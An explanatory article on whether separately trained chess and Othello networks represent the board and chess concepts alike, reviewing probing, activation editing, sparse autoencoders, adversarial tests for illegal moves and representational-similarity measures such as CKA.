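# Do separately trained chess models learn the same board and the same concepts?

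## What are chess models, and what could they agree on?

Chess models are computer programs, now mostly neural networks, that take a chess position or a list of moves and estimate the best move, the likely result, or the move a human player would make. Some learn from games they play against themselves, others from millions of games between people, and some only from the written record of moves. The rules of chess are exact and the same for all of them. Over centuries, players have also named features that matter in a position, such as a passed pawn or an exposed king, and programmers have written code to detect many of these features. Researchers can therefore check whether separately trained networks represent the same things internally. If they do, researchers can also ask whether the agreement comes from the game itself or from something else the networks' training had in common.

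### How a chess program picks a move

Every chess program has to calculate moves ahead, which programmers call search, and judge positions, which they call evaluation. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, illustrates the difference with the "Greek gift", a classic bishop sacrifice. At a glance, White has equal material and perhaps a little more space. Calculating a few moves ahead, starting with the bishop's capture on h7 and a knight check, shows that White either gives checkmate or wins material. No program can search to the end of most games, so it has to stop at some point and evaluate the position it has reached.

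For decades people wrote the evaluation by hand, but AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network with two outputs. The policy is a probability for each move. The value is the expected result of the game, on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

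DeepMind combined this network with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of future positions one simulated line at a time. At each branch, the search favours moves with few visits so far, a high policy probability and good values further down the tree. After a fixed number of simulations, the engine chooses its move from the visit counts. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined a version of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move in its training games.

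Both outputs learn from self-play: the program takes both sides, and no human game enters the training. If the search spends 600 of its 800 simulations on one move, training pulls the policy for that move towards 0.75. When the game is over, training pulls the value of its positions towards the actual result. Silver and colleagues put both aims into one quantity for the training to minimise:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

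Here z is the result, v the value, π the list of visit shares and p the policy. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The loop works because search picks slightly better moves than the policy would on its own, so the network always has a stronger player to copy. AlphaZero started from random play and passed Stockfish, the computer chess champion at the time, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games.

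An engine combines a network with search, but research on representations mostly concerns the network alone. The network can still play well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a network from the Leela project described below. In the paper's tests, BT4's policy played without any search and won all five games against a human rated above 2100.

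### The kinds of model

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code, so volunteers set out to reproduce it. Their project, Leela Chess Zero, gathers self-play games from contributors' computers, and as *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) points out, it publishes finished networks as well as checkpoints saved during training. That openness explains why so much of the outside research uses Leela. Its networks began with AlphaZero's design, a convolutional network, which slides small filters over neighbouring squares. The current ones are transformers, in which each part of the input can draw on every other part directly, and they treat the 64 squares as 64 input units, or tokens. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that their version of this design added over 100 Elo points to Leela's strength. (Elo is a rating scale on which the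 gap between two players predicts their score against each other.)

Up to version 11, Stockfish evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features that experts wrote by hand, including material, mobility, king safety and a bonus for the bishop pair. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network that returns a score for the position but no move probabilities. Alpha-beta search still chooses the move, skipping lines that one of the players would avoid. According to *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021), the network learned to predict the score that the hand-written evaluation would give after a moderately deep search. Human chess concepts therefore shaped its training, even though its inputs were only the placement of the pieces relative to the kings.

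Later versions of Stockfish complicate any comparison between engines. The developers trained Stockfish 14 on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, mixed with billions of Stockfish's own. They deleted the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 16.1, and in Stockfish 18 they added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. For Stockfish 19, the newest release, they used a strong Leela network to rescore all the training positions, which number in the hundreds of billions. A researcher who finds the same concept in Leela and a recent Stockfish is therefore comparing a network with the source of its training labels.

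Maia is built to predict human moves rather than to play as strongly as possible. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, took Leela's network design, trained it on human games from the website Lichess and removed the tree search. They made nine versions, one for each 100-point band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each version predicts best near the band it learned from. Maia is useful here because it separates design from training data, which usually vary together. It shares a design with the Leela of its time but learned from entirely different data. The same is true of its latest successor, Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built on the transformer design they also gave to Leela.

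Other chess models are language models that receive only move text. Allie, which Monroe and colleagues compare with Maia-3, is a decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. It takes the moves so far and predicts the next one. Its vocabulary has 1,968 possible moves, each written as a starting square and a destination, such as "g1f3", so the input does not specify which piece is on which square.

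| Kind of model | Is the board in the input? | Are there human games in the training? | What does it predict? | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes, with seven earlier positions | No | Move probabilities and expected result | Convolutional network |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes, usually with earlier positions | No | Move probabilities and expected result | Convolutional at first, now a transformer over 64 squares |
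| Stockfish up to version 11 | Yes | No network to train; experts wrote the features | A score for the position | Weighted sum of hand-written features |
| Stockfish from version 12 | Yes | The targets are engine evaluations, not human moves | A score for the position | Small, shallow neural network |
| Maia | Yes | Yes | The move a human of a given rating will play | Convolutional at first, a transformer in Maia-3 |
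| Move-text models such as Allie | No, only the moves so far | Yes | The next move | Decoder-only transformer |

Some models combine these types. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a group of transformers that learned from positions annotated by Stockfish and reached grandmaster level without search. Such a model has the same kind of task as AlphaZero but learns it from Stockfish's evaluations.

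### Looking for both bishops inside a network

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. They illustrate this with the bishop pair. Each player starts with one bishop on light squares and one on dark squares, and players generally consider it an advantage to keep both. The function returns 1 if the side to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other concepts return a range of numbers, such as the difference in pawns or a score for mobility. This deliberately narrow definition covers whatever someone can write down as a function of the position, and leaves out the parts of a grandmaster's understanding that nobody has managed to program.

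Researchers look for the concept in a network's activations, the numbers each layer computes for a given input. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, and each produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations for every position. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a yes or a no. Researchers fit the weights on positions whose answer they know, then test the probe on new positions. McGrath and colleagues balanced the yes and no answers, so that guessing scores 50%, and penalised large weights, because a probe with 16,384 weights can easily memorise its examples. They also ran the same procedure with random targets, and with the raw input in place of the activations.

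The bishop pair shows why the comparison with the raw input matters. AlphaZero's input contains a separate 8 × 8 grid that marks the bishops of the side to move. If the grid's 64 entries add up to two or more, that side has the bishop pair, unless a pawn has promoted to a second bishop on the same colour of square, which is rare. A linear probe can therefore detect the bishop pair from the raw input, and its success on AlphaZero's tenth layer would show only that the network has kept the information. Concepts such as mobility are harder to read from the input grids, so a probe that does better on activations than on the input is evidence that the network has computed something. In the strict sense of information theory, a layer cannot add information to its input, but it can make that information easier to extract.

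For a move-text model the bishop pair is a harder test. Consider this common opening:

e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6 b5c6 d7c6 e1g1

It is Black's turn, and Black has both bishops while White has one. The text doesn't contain the word "bishop" or any sign of a capture. To answer correctly in general, a network has to track that the piece from f1 went to b5 and then c6, where a pawn took it. In this opening, though, it could just learn that "b5c6 d7c6" very often means a traded bishop, so a convincing test needs unfamiliar games.

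A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. A causal intervention tests for use by changing activations while the network is running. For instance, a researcher can push them in the direction that the probe associates with "both bishops" and check whether the value rises as predicted. In another version, activation patching, the network processes two positions that differ in one respect, such as a knight in place of one of the bishops, and the researcher copies activations from one computation into the other. Suitable pairs are hard to find because replacing a bishop with a knight also changes which squares the piece attacks, and a network that takes earlier positions as input also needs a consistent history. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025)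 avoids the history problem by using a retrained Leela network that takes only the current board as input.

### Five strengths of agreement

With these tools, "two models agree" can mean at least five things, from the weakest claim to the most visible one:

1. A probe can read the same property out of both networks.
2. The property appears at a similar depth in the layers and at a similar time in training.
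3. The activations have a similar geometry, so that positions close together in one network are close together in the other.
4. Both networks use the property in the same way, and the same intervention shifts their outputs alike.
5. The models choose the same moves.

Finding readable concepts in two networks does not establish the later items on the list. An invented pair of networks, A and B, shows how the inference can fail at each step.

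A probe can detect the same concept in two models, A and B, even if the concept develops differently in each. For example, the bishop pair might be detectable in A from the second layer on and early in training, but in B only near the output and after hundreds of thousands of training steps.

Now suppose that depth and timing match as well, and that each network stores just two numbers at that layer, one for the bishop pair (1 or 0) and one for the lead in pawns. A multiplies the bishop number by 10, and B multiplies the pawn number by 10. Probes read both properties perfectly from both networks, but the distances between positions differ. In A, a position with the bishop pair and level pawns is 3 away from one with the pair and a three-pawn lead, and 10 away from one with level pawns and no pair. In B those distances are 30 and 1, so the nearest neighbour has changed. In real networks, the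 activations also do not line up one by one. A layer of BT4 has 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 of them, four times as many as a layer of AlphaZero, so researchers need measures of representational similarity that can compare spaces of different sizes.

Two models can have identical geometry at one layer but use it differently in later layers. A's later layers may raise the value whenever the bishop pair is present, while B's do not use that feature, perhaps because other features already carry the necessary information. Intervening on the feature would then change A's value but not B's.

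Even if both networks give the bishop pair the same bonus, they can play differently. For example, if A places more weight on king safety than B does, A trades off a bishop in a position where keeping both exposes the king, while B keeps them.

Choosing the same moves also doesn't show that two models have the same representations. When the opponent has just captured a queen, nearly any competent program recaptures, whatever its activations look like. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared 15 versions of Stockfish with different limits on search depth and found that the stronger versions were better at predicting human moves at almost every skill level, including those of players far weaker than the engine. Players at all levels are drawn to good moves to some extent, so two models can match on many moves simply because both play well.

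Different moves can also be misleading evidence about what networks represent, at least when the engines search before they move. Maharaj and colleagues gave Stockfish 14 and Leela a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, an endgame study with a forced win that starts with a knight check. Stockfish found the check after about 24 minutes. Leela still ranked it fourth after examining 60 million positions, 92.5% of which followed from one other move. But once the experimenters played the check for it, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed around 500 million. Much of the disagreement came from where the engines had searched, so their choice of move alone couldn't show whether their networks represented the position differently.

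## Do models trained only on written moves keep track of the board?

Unlike AlphaZero and Leela, a network that receives only written moves is not given the board as input. If researchers can find the board inside such a network, it has learned to work out the position from the moves.

### Prompting with half a move

An early test of this needed no probe. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained language models on games written as pairs of squares, such as "g1f3", with each square as one token. They borrowed the 12-layer design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but started from random weights, so the network began with no English and no chess. After training, they gave it the opening of an unfamiliar game and half of the next move:

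e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1

The network's next token predicts where the piece on f1 will go. That piece is a bishop, which can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the network has not identified the piece as a bishop, because bishops move diagonally. A prediction of g2 would suggest that it has missed the white pawn there.

The test positions came after 51 to 100 moves, and the prompts left out pawns because their moves are fairly limited. The network predicted a legal destination 74.0% of the time with 15,000 training games, 92.9% with 50,000, and 97.7% with 200,000. Toshniwal and colleagues then prompted the network trained on 200,000 games with a piece that could legally move but that the player had not chosen, and its score fell to 91.9%. Such a piece often has legal moves but no sensible ones, so the network was less reliable when only the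 rules could guide its prediction.

Naming a legal destination requires knowing the rules as well as the position. To test only whether the network knew where the pieces were, the researchers inserted the letter of the moving piece before some of the moves in the training games. They could then end a prompt with "N" and check whether the network named a square with a knight on it. After training on 200,000 games, the network was right every time for the type of piece that the player moved next, and 99.6% of the time for other types. It had some help, because the inserted letters gave it information that plain move text lacks.

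The networks also depended on access to the whole game. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited attention to the last 50 tokens, the score with 50,000 training games dropped from 92.9% to 86.0%. The current position is almost all a player needs to find the legal moves, so a network that carried a complete board forward would have little need for earlier moves. An LSTM, an older kind of network that keeps a running summary instead of looking back at the text, scored 73.8%.

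### Reading 64 squares from the activations

The prompts test only the network's output. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) examined the activations of two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, trained on the same 16 million human games from Lichess. The input was ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. This notation gives the piece type and destination but usually omits the starting square, so the network has to infer which knight can reach f3.

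The 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer network 99.8%. Memorised games can't account for this, because all 100 games in a sample of those played had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

At each layer, each network represents the game so far as 512 numbers. Karvonen trained a linear probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe uses a 512 × 13 table of weights to turn those numbers into 13 scores, one for an empty square and one for each of the six piece types on either side. The highest score determines the probe's prediction. Karvonen labelled pieces by whether they belong to the side to move, and trained separate sets of probes for White's and Black's turns. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games that the networks had not seen in training and tested them on another 10,000.

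The best probes identified the contents of a square correctly 99.6% of the time in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the 8-layer one. Karvonen also ran the same procedure on untrained networks with random weights, and the probes still scored 74.7% and 75.0%.

Much of that baseline accuracy comes from empty squares. Half the board is empty at the start of a game, and every capture empties another square. After 16 captures, a probe that always predicts "empty" is right on 48 of 64 squares, or 75%. A probe can also learn what usually stands on its square, such as a white king on g1 after castling. An untrained network mixes up its input without erasing it, so its activations probably still contain clues such as how long the game has lasted.

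Karvonen's breakdown by piece type supports this explanation. It uses the F1 score, which combines how often the probe is right when it reports a piece with what share of those pieces it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Probes on untrained networks scored about 0.82 on empty squares but only 0.47 to 0.68 on pieces, while probes on trained networks scored at least 0.97 on everything. The probes misread about 16 squares per position in an untrained network, compared with about one square in every four positions in the trained 16-layer network.

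In the trained 8-layer network, accuracy peaked around layer 6, but the trained 16-layer network didn't reach a similar level until about layer 12. Karvonen had expected a network to work out the board as early as possible and spend the remaining layers choosing a move. Instead, both networks reached this level roughly three quarters of the way through. They therefore match in relative depth as well as in what can be read from them, although they were trained on the same games and had nearly the same design.

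### Deleting a piece from the activations

To find out whether the networks use this board, Karvonen edited it. Suppose the network is about to move a white pawn from c2 to c3. The probe for c2 has a direction in the 512 numbers that corresponds to "own pawn". Karvonen subtracted that direction while the network was running:

x′ = x − αp

Here x is the network's activations at a layer, p is the direction for a pawn on c2, and α sets the strength of the edit. The written game stayed the same, so the text still implied a pawn on c2. Karvonen sampled five new moves from the network and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn. The full test covered 5,000 positions, and in each one the edit removed a piece that the network was about to move.

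| Network | Moves legal on the real board | Moves legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without the edit, about 41% of moves were legal on the altered board, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92.0% and 90.4%.

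Part of that rise could occur even if the edit only stopped the network from moving the deleted piece, since most of its remaining moves would be legal. But the share of moves that were legal on the real board fell at the same time, which is more informative. In Karvonen's example, deleting the pawn on c2 makes it legal for a queen on d3 to move there. In the 16-layer network, the edited moves were legal on the altered board 6.6 percentage points more often than on the real one, so at least 6.6% of them were legal only because the piece was gone. The network was treating the square as empty when it moved its other pieces, which is good evidence that the board in its activations affects its play.

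After Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn, the probes' readings of the other pawns also became less distinct, and around 8% of the 16-layer network's moves were illegal even on the altered board. Trying different edit strengths for each position until the moves came out legal raised the success rate to about 98%. This is an upper limit, because the strengths were chosen using the same test that measures success.

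The effect also depended heavily on which layer was edited. Without any edit, the result was 41.0%. When Karvonen edited only one layer of the 8-layer network, the best result was 85.5%, from a layer in the middle. Editing the first layer gave 7.7%, and editing the last gave 42.5%. By the last layer, the network has probably already used the board to choose its move, so changing the board there makes little difference.

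### Finding pieces without telling the method what to look for

A probe is trained on labels, so it finds the directions that best match the researcher's description of the board. It can't show whether the network itself divides the position into pieces and squares. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) approached this question by applying sparse autoencoders, which receive no labels, to the 8-layer chess network after its sixth layer.

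A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild each position's 512 activations accurately as a sum of a few features from a list of 4,096 or 8,192. Nothing in that training refers to chess, and the researchers used the true board only afterwards, to check what the features represented.

Many features responded to superficial things, such as particular characters in the text. Others matched something on the board. One was active when the side to move had a knight on f3, and another when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood.

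Karvonen and colleagues measured the match in two ways, using 768 properties of the form "this piece is on this square". For coverage, they took the best feature for each property and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they picked out features that are at least 95% reliable as signs of some property, then used them together to rebuild the positions in 1,000 new games. Board reconstruction ignores empty squares, which removes the problem with the earlier baseline.

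| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Sparse autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The difference between 0.01 and 0.85 is much harder to dismiss than the difference between the probes' 75% and 99%. Much of the board can be recovered from features that the autoencoder found without seeing any boards, although these scores are the best from more than 500 autoencoders.

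The low coverage shows that the features do not correspond neatly to individual pieces. For example, a feature might be active only in a typical castled position, with the king on g1 and pawns in front of it. It would reliably indicate a king on g1 but would be inactive in many other positions with the king there. Several such features can jointly give the right board even though none of them individually represents "king on g1". The autoencoders also did worse than the linear probes, so they had not captured everything in the activations. All these results come from one trained chess network, so they can't show whether a second network would produce the same features.

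### Searching for games that lead to illegal moves

All these tests measure how often a network is right on a sample of positions. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tried to find the positions where it is wrong. They call a model sound if its chosen next move is legal after every legal game. No one can check every game, but a single counterexample proves that a model is not sound.

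They trained 24 networks, one for each combination of six training sets and four objectives, including the usual one of predicting the next token. All had the same GPT-2 design and square-by-square notation that Toshniwal and colleagues had used. Three of the training sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by Stockfish against engines of varying strength, and the 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen had used.

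To look for failures, Balogh and Jelasity had an attacker play White against each network, starting from the first ten moves of 1,000 games in that network's training set. The attacker made only legal moves, but it could see the network's probabilities. Before each turn, it checked how the network would reply to every legal move, then played the one that made an illegal reply most likely. A refined version added up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the most probable one.

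The table gives results for the networks trained only to predict the next token. The attacker in the last column uses the refined method.

| Training games | Legal moves in unseen games | Rule broken against a random opponent | Rule broken against the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% of games | 100% of games |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
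| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.8% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.9% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

None of the 24 networks was sound. The Lichess network made legal moves 99.85% of the time in unseen games, but the attacker got it to make an illegal move in 48.1% of its games. Some of this contrast comes from counting by game instead of by move. If a network makes 40 moves in a game and each has a 99.85% chance of being legal, it will make at least one illegal move in about 6% of games. That is not far from the Lichess network's 10.7% failure rate against random moves. The attacker caused the increase from 10.7% to 48.1%, which shows that the errors are concentrated in positions that a deliberate search can reach.

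Balogh and Jelasity counted a network as breaking the rules if it made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. In the Lichess data, about 70% of games stop before the rules require it, usually because someone resigns, so a network trained to predict those games may learn to end games early. When the Lichess network's opponent played the moves that the network rated most likely, 21.2% of games failed because the network wrongly predicted the end and 3.0% because it made an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity report that in nearly all other cases, most successful attacks led to an illegal move.

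The Lichess and Stockfish networks look safer than those trained on random games, but familiar positions seem to explain part of their advantage. A network that has learned to predict good moves predicts only a few candidate moves and tends to bring the game back towards positions like those in its training data. Balogh and Jelasity tested this by starting the Lichess network from random openings. With the basic attack, it failed in about 39% of games after normal openings, 66.7% after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. This fits an earlier result from Toshniwal and colleagues, whose network was less accurate when prompted with a piece that the player did not want to move.

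One training objective was to predict all legal moves equally, which should teach the rules more directly. With this objective, 99.98% of the Lichess network's moves were legal in unseen games, but it broke a rule in 91.4% of games against a random opponent. Balogh and Jelasity found that such networks often played well for a long time, then became extremely unreliable after 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data. They take this as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board independent of game length.

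GPT-2's design offers a narrower explanation. The model learns a separate vector for each place in the text, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training game are never trained. A network could therefore represent the board well and still fail when it has to use these vectors. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 networks with the design of LLaMA, a later family of language models from Meta that handles places in the text differently. Some of these could make legal moves after move 150, but the LLaMA networks were no safer overall. Under the basic attack, the Lichess version failed in 65.9% of games, and most of the LLaMA errors came before move 150.

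### Do the networks use the board that probes find?

Karvonen concluded from the deletions that the board has a causal role. Balogh and Jelasity concluded the opposite for most of their own models, based on several indirect tests.

In one test, the attacker chose moves to make the probe misread the board as badly as possible. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, moves that confuse the probe should also confuse the network. The attacker did increase the probe's errors. It made the next-token networks trained on random games break the rules in 54% to 89% of games, and the Lichess network in about 6%, but an opponent playing at random succeeded more often against each of these networks.

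Balogh and Jelasity also checked the illegal moves that this attack did produce against the probe's version of the board. For the Lichess network, only 19.3% were legal on that board. (The paper's caption and main text define this ratio in opposite ways, but only the caption's definition fits the paper's conclusion.) In about four fifths of the failures, the probe's board was accurate enough to show that the move was illegal, but the network played it anyway.

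Balogh and Jelasity also trained the network and the probe together, so that the network had to represent the board in a form the probe could easily read. For the Lichess network, the probe's accuracy on squares with pieces rose from 91.8% to 99.99%. The share of legal moves in unseen games stayed almost the same, at 99.83% compared with 99.85%. They call the benefits of this training negligible, though their results after random openings are less clear. In games against a random opponent that began with 60 random moves, the Lichess network failed 34.3% of the time with joint training and 49.5% without it. Each setting had only one network, so it is impossible to tell how much of that difference is due to chance.

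They also calculated which small change in the activations would most improve the probe's answer, and which would most improve the next-token prediction. The directions of these two changes were almost at right angles in every network, so making either small change at that layer would do almost nothing to improve the other result.

The choice of layer may explain much of the conflict with Karvonen. Balogh and Jelasity attached their probes to the last layer, and in Karvonen's 8-layer network, editing the last layer also had almost no effect, while edits to the middle layers worked. A network could use the board representation in its middle layers to choose a move and still carry an unused copy to the last layer. Training the network and probe together could encourage this, because a separate copy at the last layer is enough for the probe to be accurate.

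The two sets of models also differ in design, notation and training, so this explanation needs a direct test. Neither paper includes one, but researchers could repeat Karvonen's deletions in the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks, especially in the positions where the attacks succeed. For now, Karvonen's edits are the stronger evidence about whether a network uses its internal board, because Karvonen changed that board and observed the effect on the network's moves. The later tests show that an accurate probe at the last layer is poor evidence that the network uses the information the probe reads.

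### What remains of the "world model"

Karvonen calls the network's internal representation of the board a world model, but Balogh and Jelasity use the term more strictly. In the weaker sense, a network has a world model if it represents where the pieces are and uses that information to some extent. The probes and deletions support this for Karvonen's two networks, and the sparse autoencoders add evidence from one of them. In the stronger sense, the network must also apply the rules correctly in any legal position, including strange ones. None of Balogh and Jelasity's 24 GPT-2 networks meets that standard, and their failures were hard to predict from their high accuracy on ordinary games.

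The illegal moves suggest that the networks make errors about both the board and the rules. Balogh and Jelasity sorted these moves by type. Trying to move a piece from an empty square, or moving one of the opponent's pieces, points to a mistaken board. But two other types were among the most common in every network: choosing a piece that could not legally move, for example because another piece blocked it, and a mixed group that included jumping over pieces, castling illegally and putting the king next to the enemy king. A network could make these mistakes because it had the board wrong, or because it had the board right but had not fully learned the rules.

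In these more complex errors, networks trained on random games had the most trouble with king moves, while those trained to predict the next token in large collections of real games had the most trouble with pawn moves. So two networks may have learned different approximations of the rules from their training games, even when a probe can read the board well in both.

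## Do separately trained sequence models encode the board in the same way?

Karvonen used linear probes to read the board almost perfectly from two chess networks, but fitted a separate set of probes to each, so the networks may still encode the board differently. Researchers have compared activations directly between models trained on Othello, which has simpler rules, but apparently not yet between language models trained on chess moves.

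### Comparing activations directly

The most widely used measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. A researcher gives two networks the same positions and writes the first network's activations as a table X, with one row per position and one column per activation. The second network's activations form a table Y. After subtracting the mean from every column, the researcher computes:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

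Each ‖·‖ is a Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An entry of XᵀY is large when an activation in one network rises and falls with an activation in the other. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. The networks can have different numbers of activations because only the rows of X and Y have to match.

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling. This makes sense for comparing separately trained models, because which activation carries which property is largely an accident of training. CKA does respond when one network stretches some directions more than others, and the effect can be drastic.

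Consider four positions that differ in whose turn it is and in the colour of the piece on one square. Let a be 1 if White is to move and −1 if Black is. Let b be 1 for a white piece and −1 for a black one. Let c be 1 if the piece belongs to the side to move and −1 otherwise. Model A stores b and 3a, and model B stores b and 3c.

| Position | a (turn) | b (colour) | c (owner) | Model A: b, 3a | Model B: b, 3c |
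|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1, 3 | −1, −3 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1, −3 | 1, −3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1, −3 | −1, 3 |

A probe can read the piece's colour perfectly from either model, because the colour is the first number in both. But the two tables share only b. Multiplying b by itself and adding up the four positions gives 4, and every other combination of a column in A with a column in B gives 0, so the numerator is 4² = 16. Within each model, multiplying each column by itself in the same way gives 4 and 36, so each norm in the denominator is √(4² + 36²) = √1312. The CKA is therefore 16/1312 = 1/82, about 0.012.

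If we rotate model A's pairs of numbers by 45 degrees, both new numbers mix colour with turn, so neither gives the piece's colour on its own. The CKA between A and this rotated copy is still exactly 1.

Since c is a times b, anyone could work out the contents of B from A by multiplying A's two numbers and rescaling. CKA, like a linear probe, doesn't multiply those numbers together, so the low score for A and B doesn't mean that one of them is missing information.

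The score is low because the shared feature accounts for only a tenth of the variance in each model. If one model stored 3b and a and the other stored 3b and c, they would have the same features as before but a CKA of 81/82. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) derives the general rule that changing one component of the activations affects CKA in proportion to the square of that component's variance. A high CKA therefore mostly reflects the few largest components, and models with a low CKA can still share many small features.

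Using few positions also inflates CKA. With only two, any two networks that tell them apart have a CKA of 1, because two points always lie on a line. More positions reduce this inflation, but according to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), CKA has no unbiased estimator. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from the same number of positions.

### Testing the measures on networks that differ only in seed

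Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether similarity measures behave sensibly in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They used versions of BERT, an early Google language model, that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights. For five pairs of networks, they compared each layer of one with every layer of both. They reasoned that a good measure should rate layer 7 of one network as closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own network.

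CKA passed this test, rating the two seventh layers as more alike than layer 7 and layers 4 or 10 of the same network. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure, passed only when the layers compared within the same network were four or five apart. It rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and takes the remaining mismatch as the distance. A weighted form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) failed, rating the two seventh layers as less alike than layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. Basic CCA finds directions in the two networks that correlate, however little of the activations they account for. For models A and B above, its average correlation would be 0.5, because one direction matches perfectly and the other not at all.

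Ding and colleagues then tested for the opposite failure. They deleted components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and recorded when the damage exceeded the difference between two seeds on each measure. On CKA, this happened only after 97% of the components were gone, when a probe for whether a sentence was positive or negative had dropped from 80% to 63% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). The Procrustes distance crossed the threshold at about 85%, with the probe at 70%, and the weighted CCA at about 55%, with the probe at 75%.

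Information about a single square of the chessboard may take up a small part of a network's activations, so two networks could encode many squares differently and still have a high CKA.

The seed test also rests on Ding and colleagues' intuition that networks with different seeds are similar, which is part of what this comparison of chess models is meant to find out. If researchers choose CKA because it passes that test, they can't then use a high CKA between two seeds as independent proof that the seeds agree. Ding and colleagues partly avoided this problem by checking the measures against behaviour. In BERT, changing the layer affected probe accuracy much more than changing the seed did, so a measure that tracks what the activations can be used for should respond more to the layer. The Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure across their benchmarks, but on some tests of unfamiliar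 data no measure did better than chance.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line between two of the player's own. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on sequences of random legal moves. They could read the board from its activations with nonlinear probes, but linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did poorly.

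Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the problem was the labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the side to move and those of its opponent. The table gives accuracy at the best layer.

| Method | Labels | Squares correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state of the square at that move | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
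| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe on an untrained network reached at most 37%. The linear black-and-white probe's 75% is only slightly above what a probe would score by finding every empty square and guessing the colour of each disc at random. Just under half the squares are empty on average over a full game, so that probe would score about 73%.

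The four positions in the earlier table show why the labels matter so much. Suppose a network stores whose turn it is (a) and who owns the disc (c). The disc's colour (b) is a times c. It is uncorrelated with both a and c, so a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of them, cannot recover it. A nonlinear probe can, because it can multiply a and c.

OthelloGPT probably stores the board this way because it predicts both players' moves. On every turn, the player to move must enclose the opponent's discs between their own. By representing discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white", the network can apply the same weights on every turn instead of having to swap the colours on every other move. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier in the sequence, attended only to the mover's own previous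 moves, while others attended only to the opponent's.

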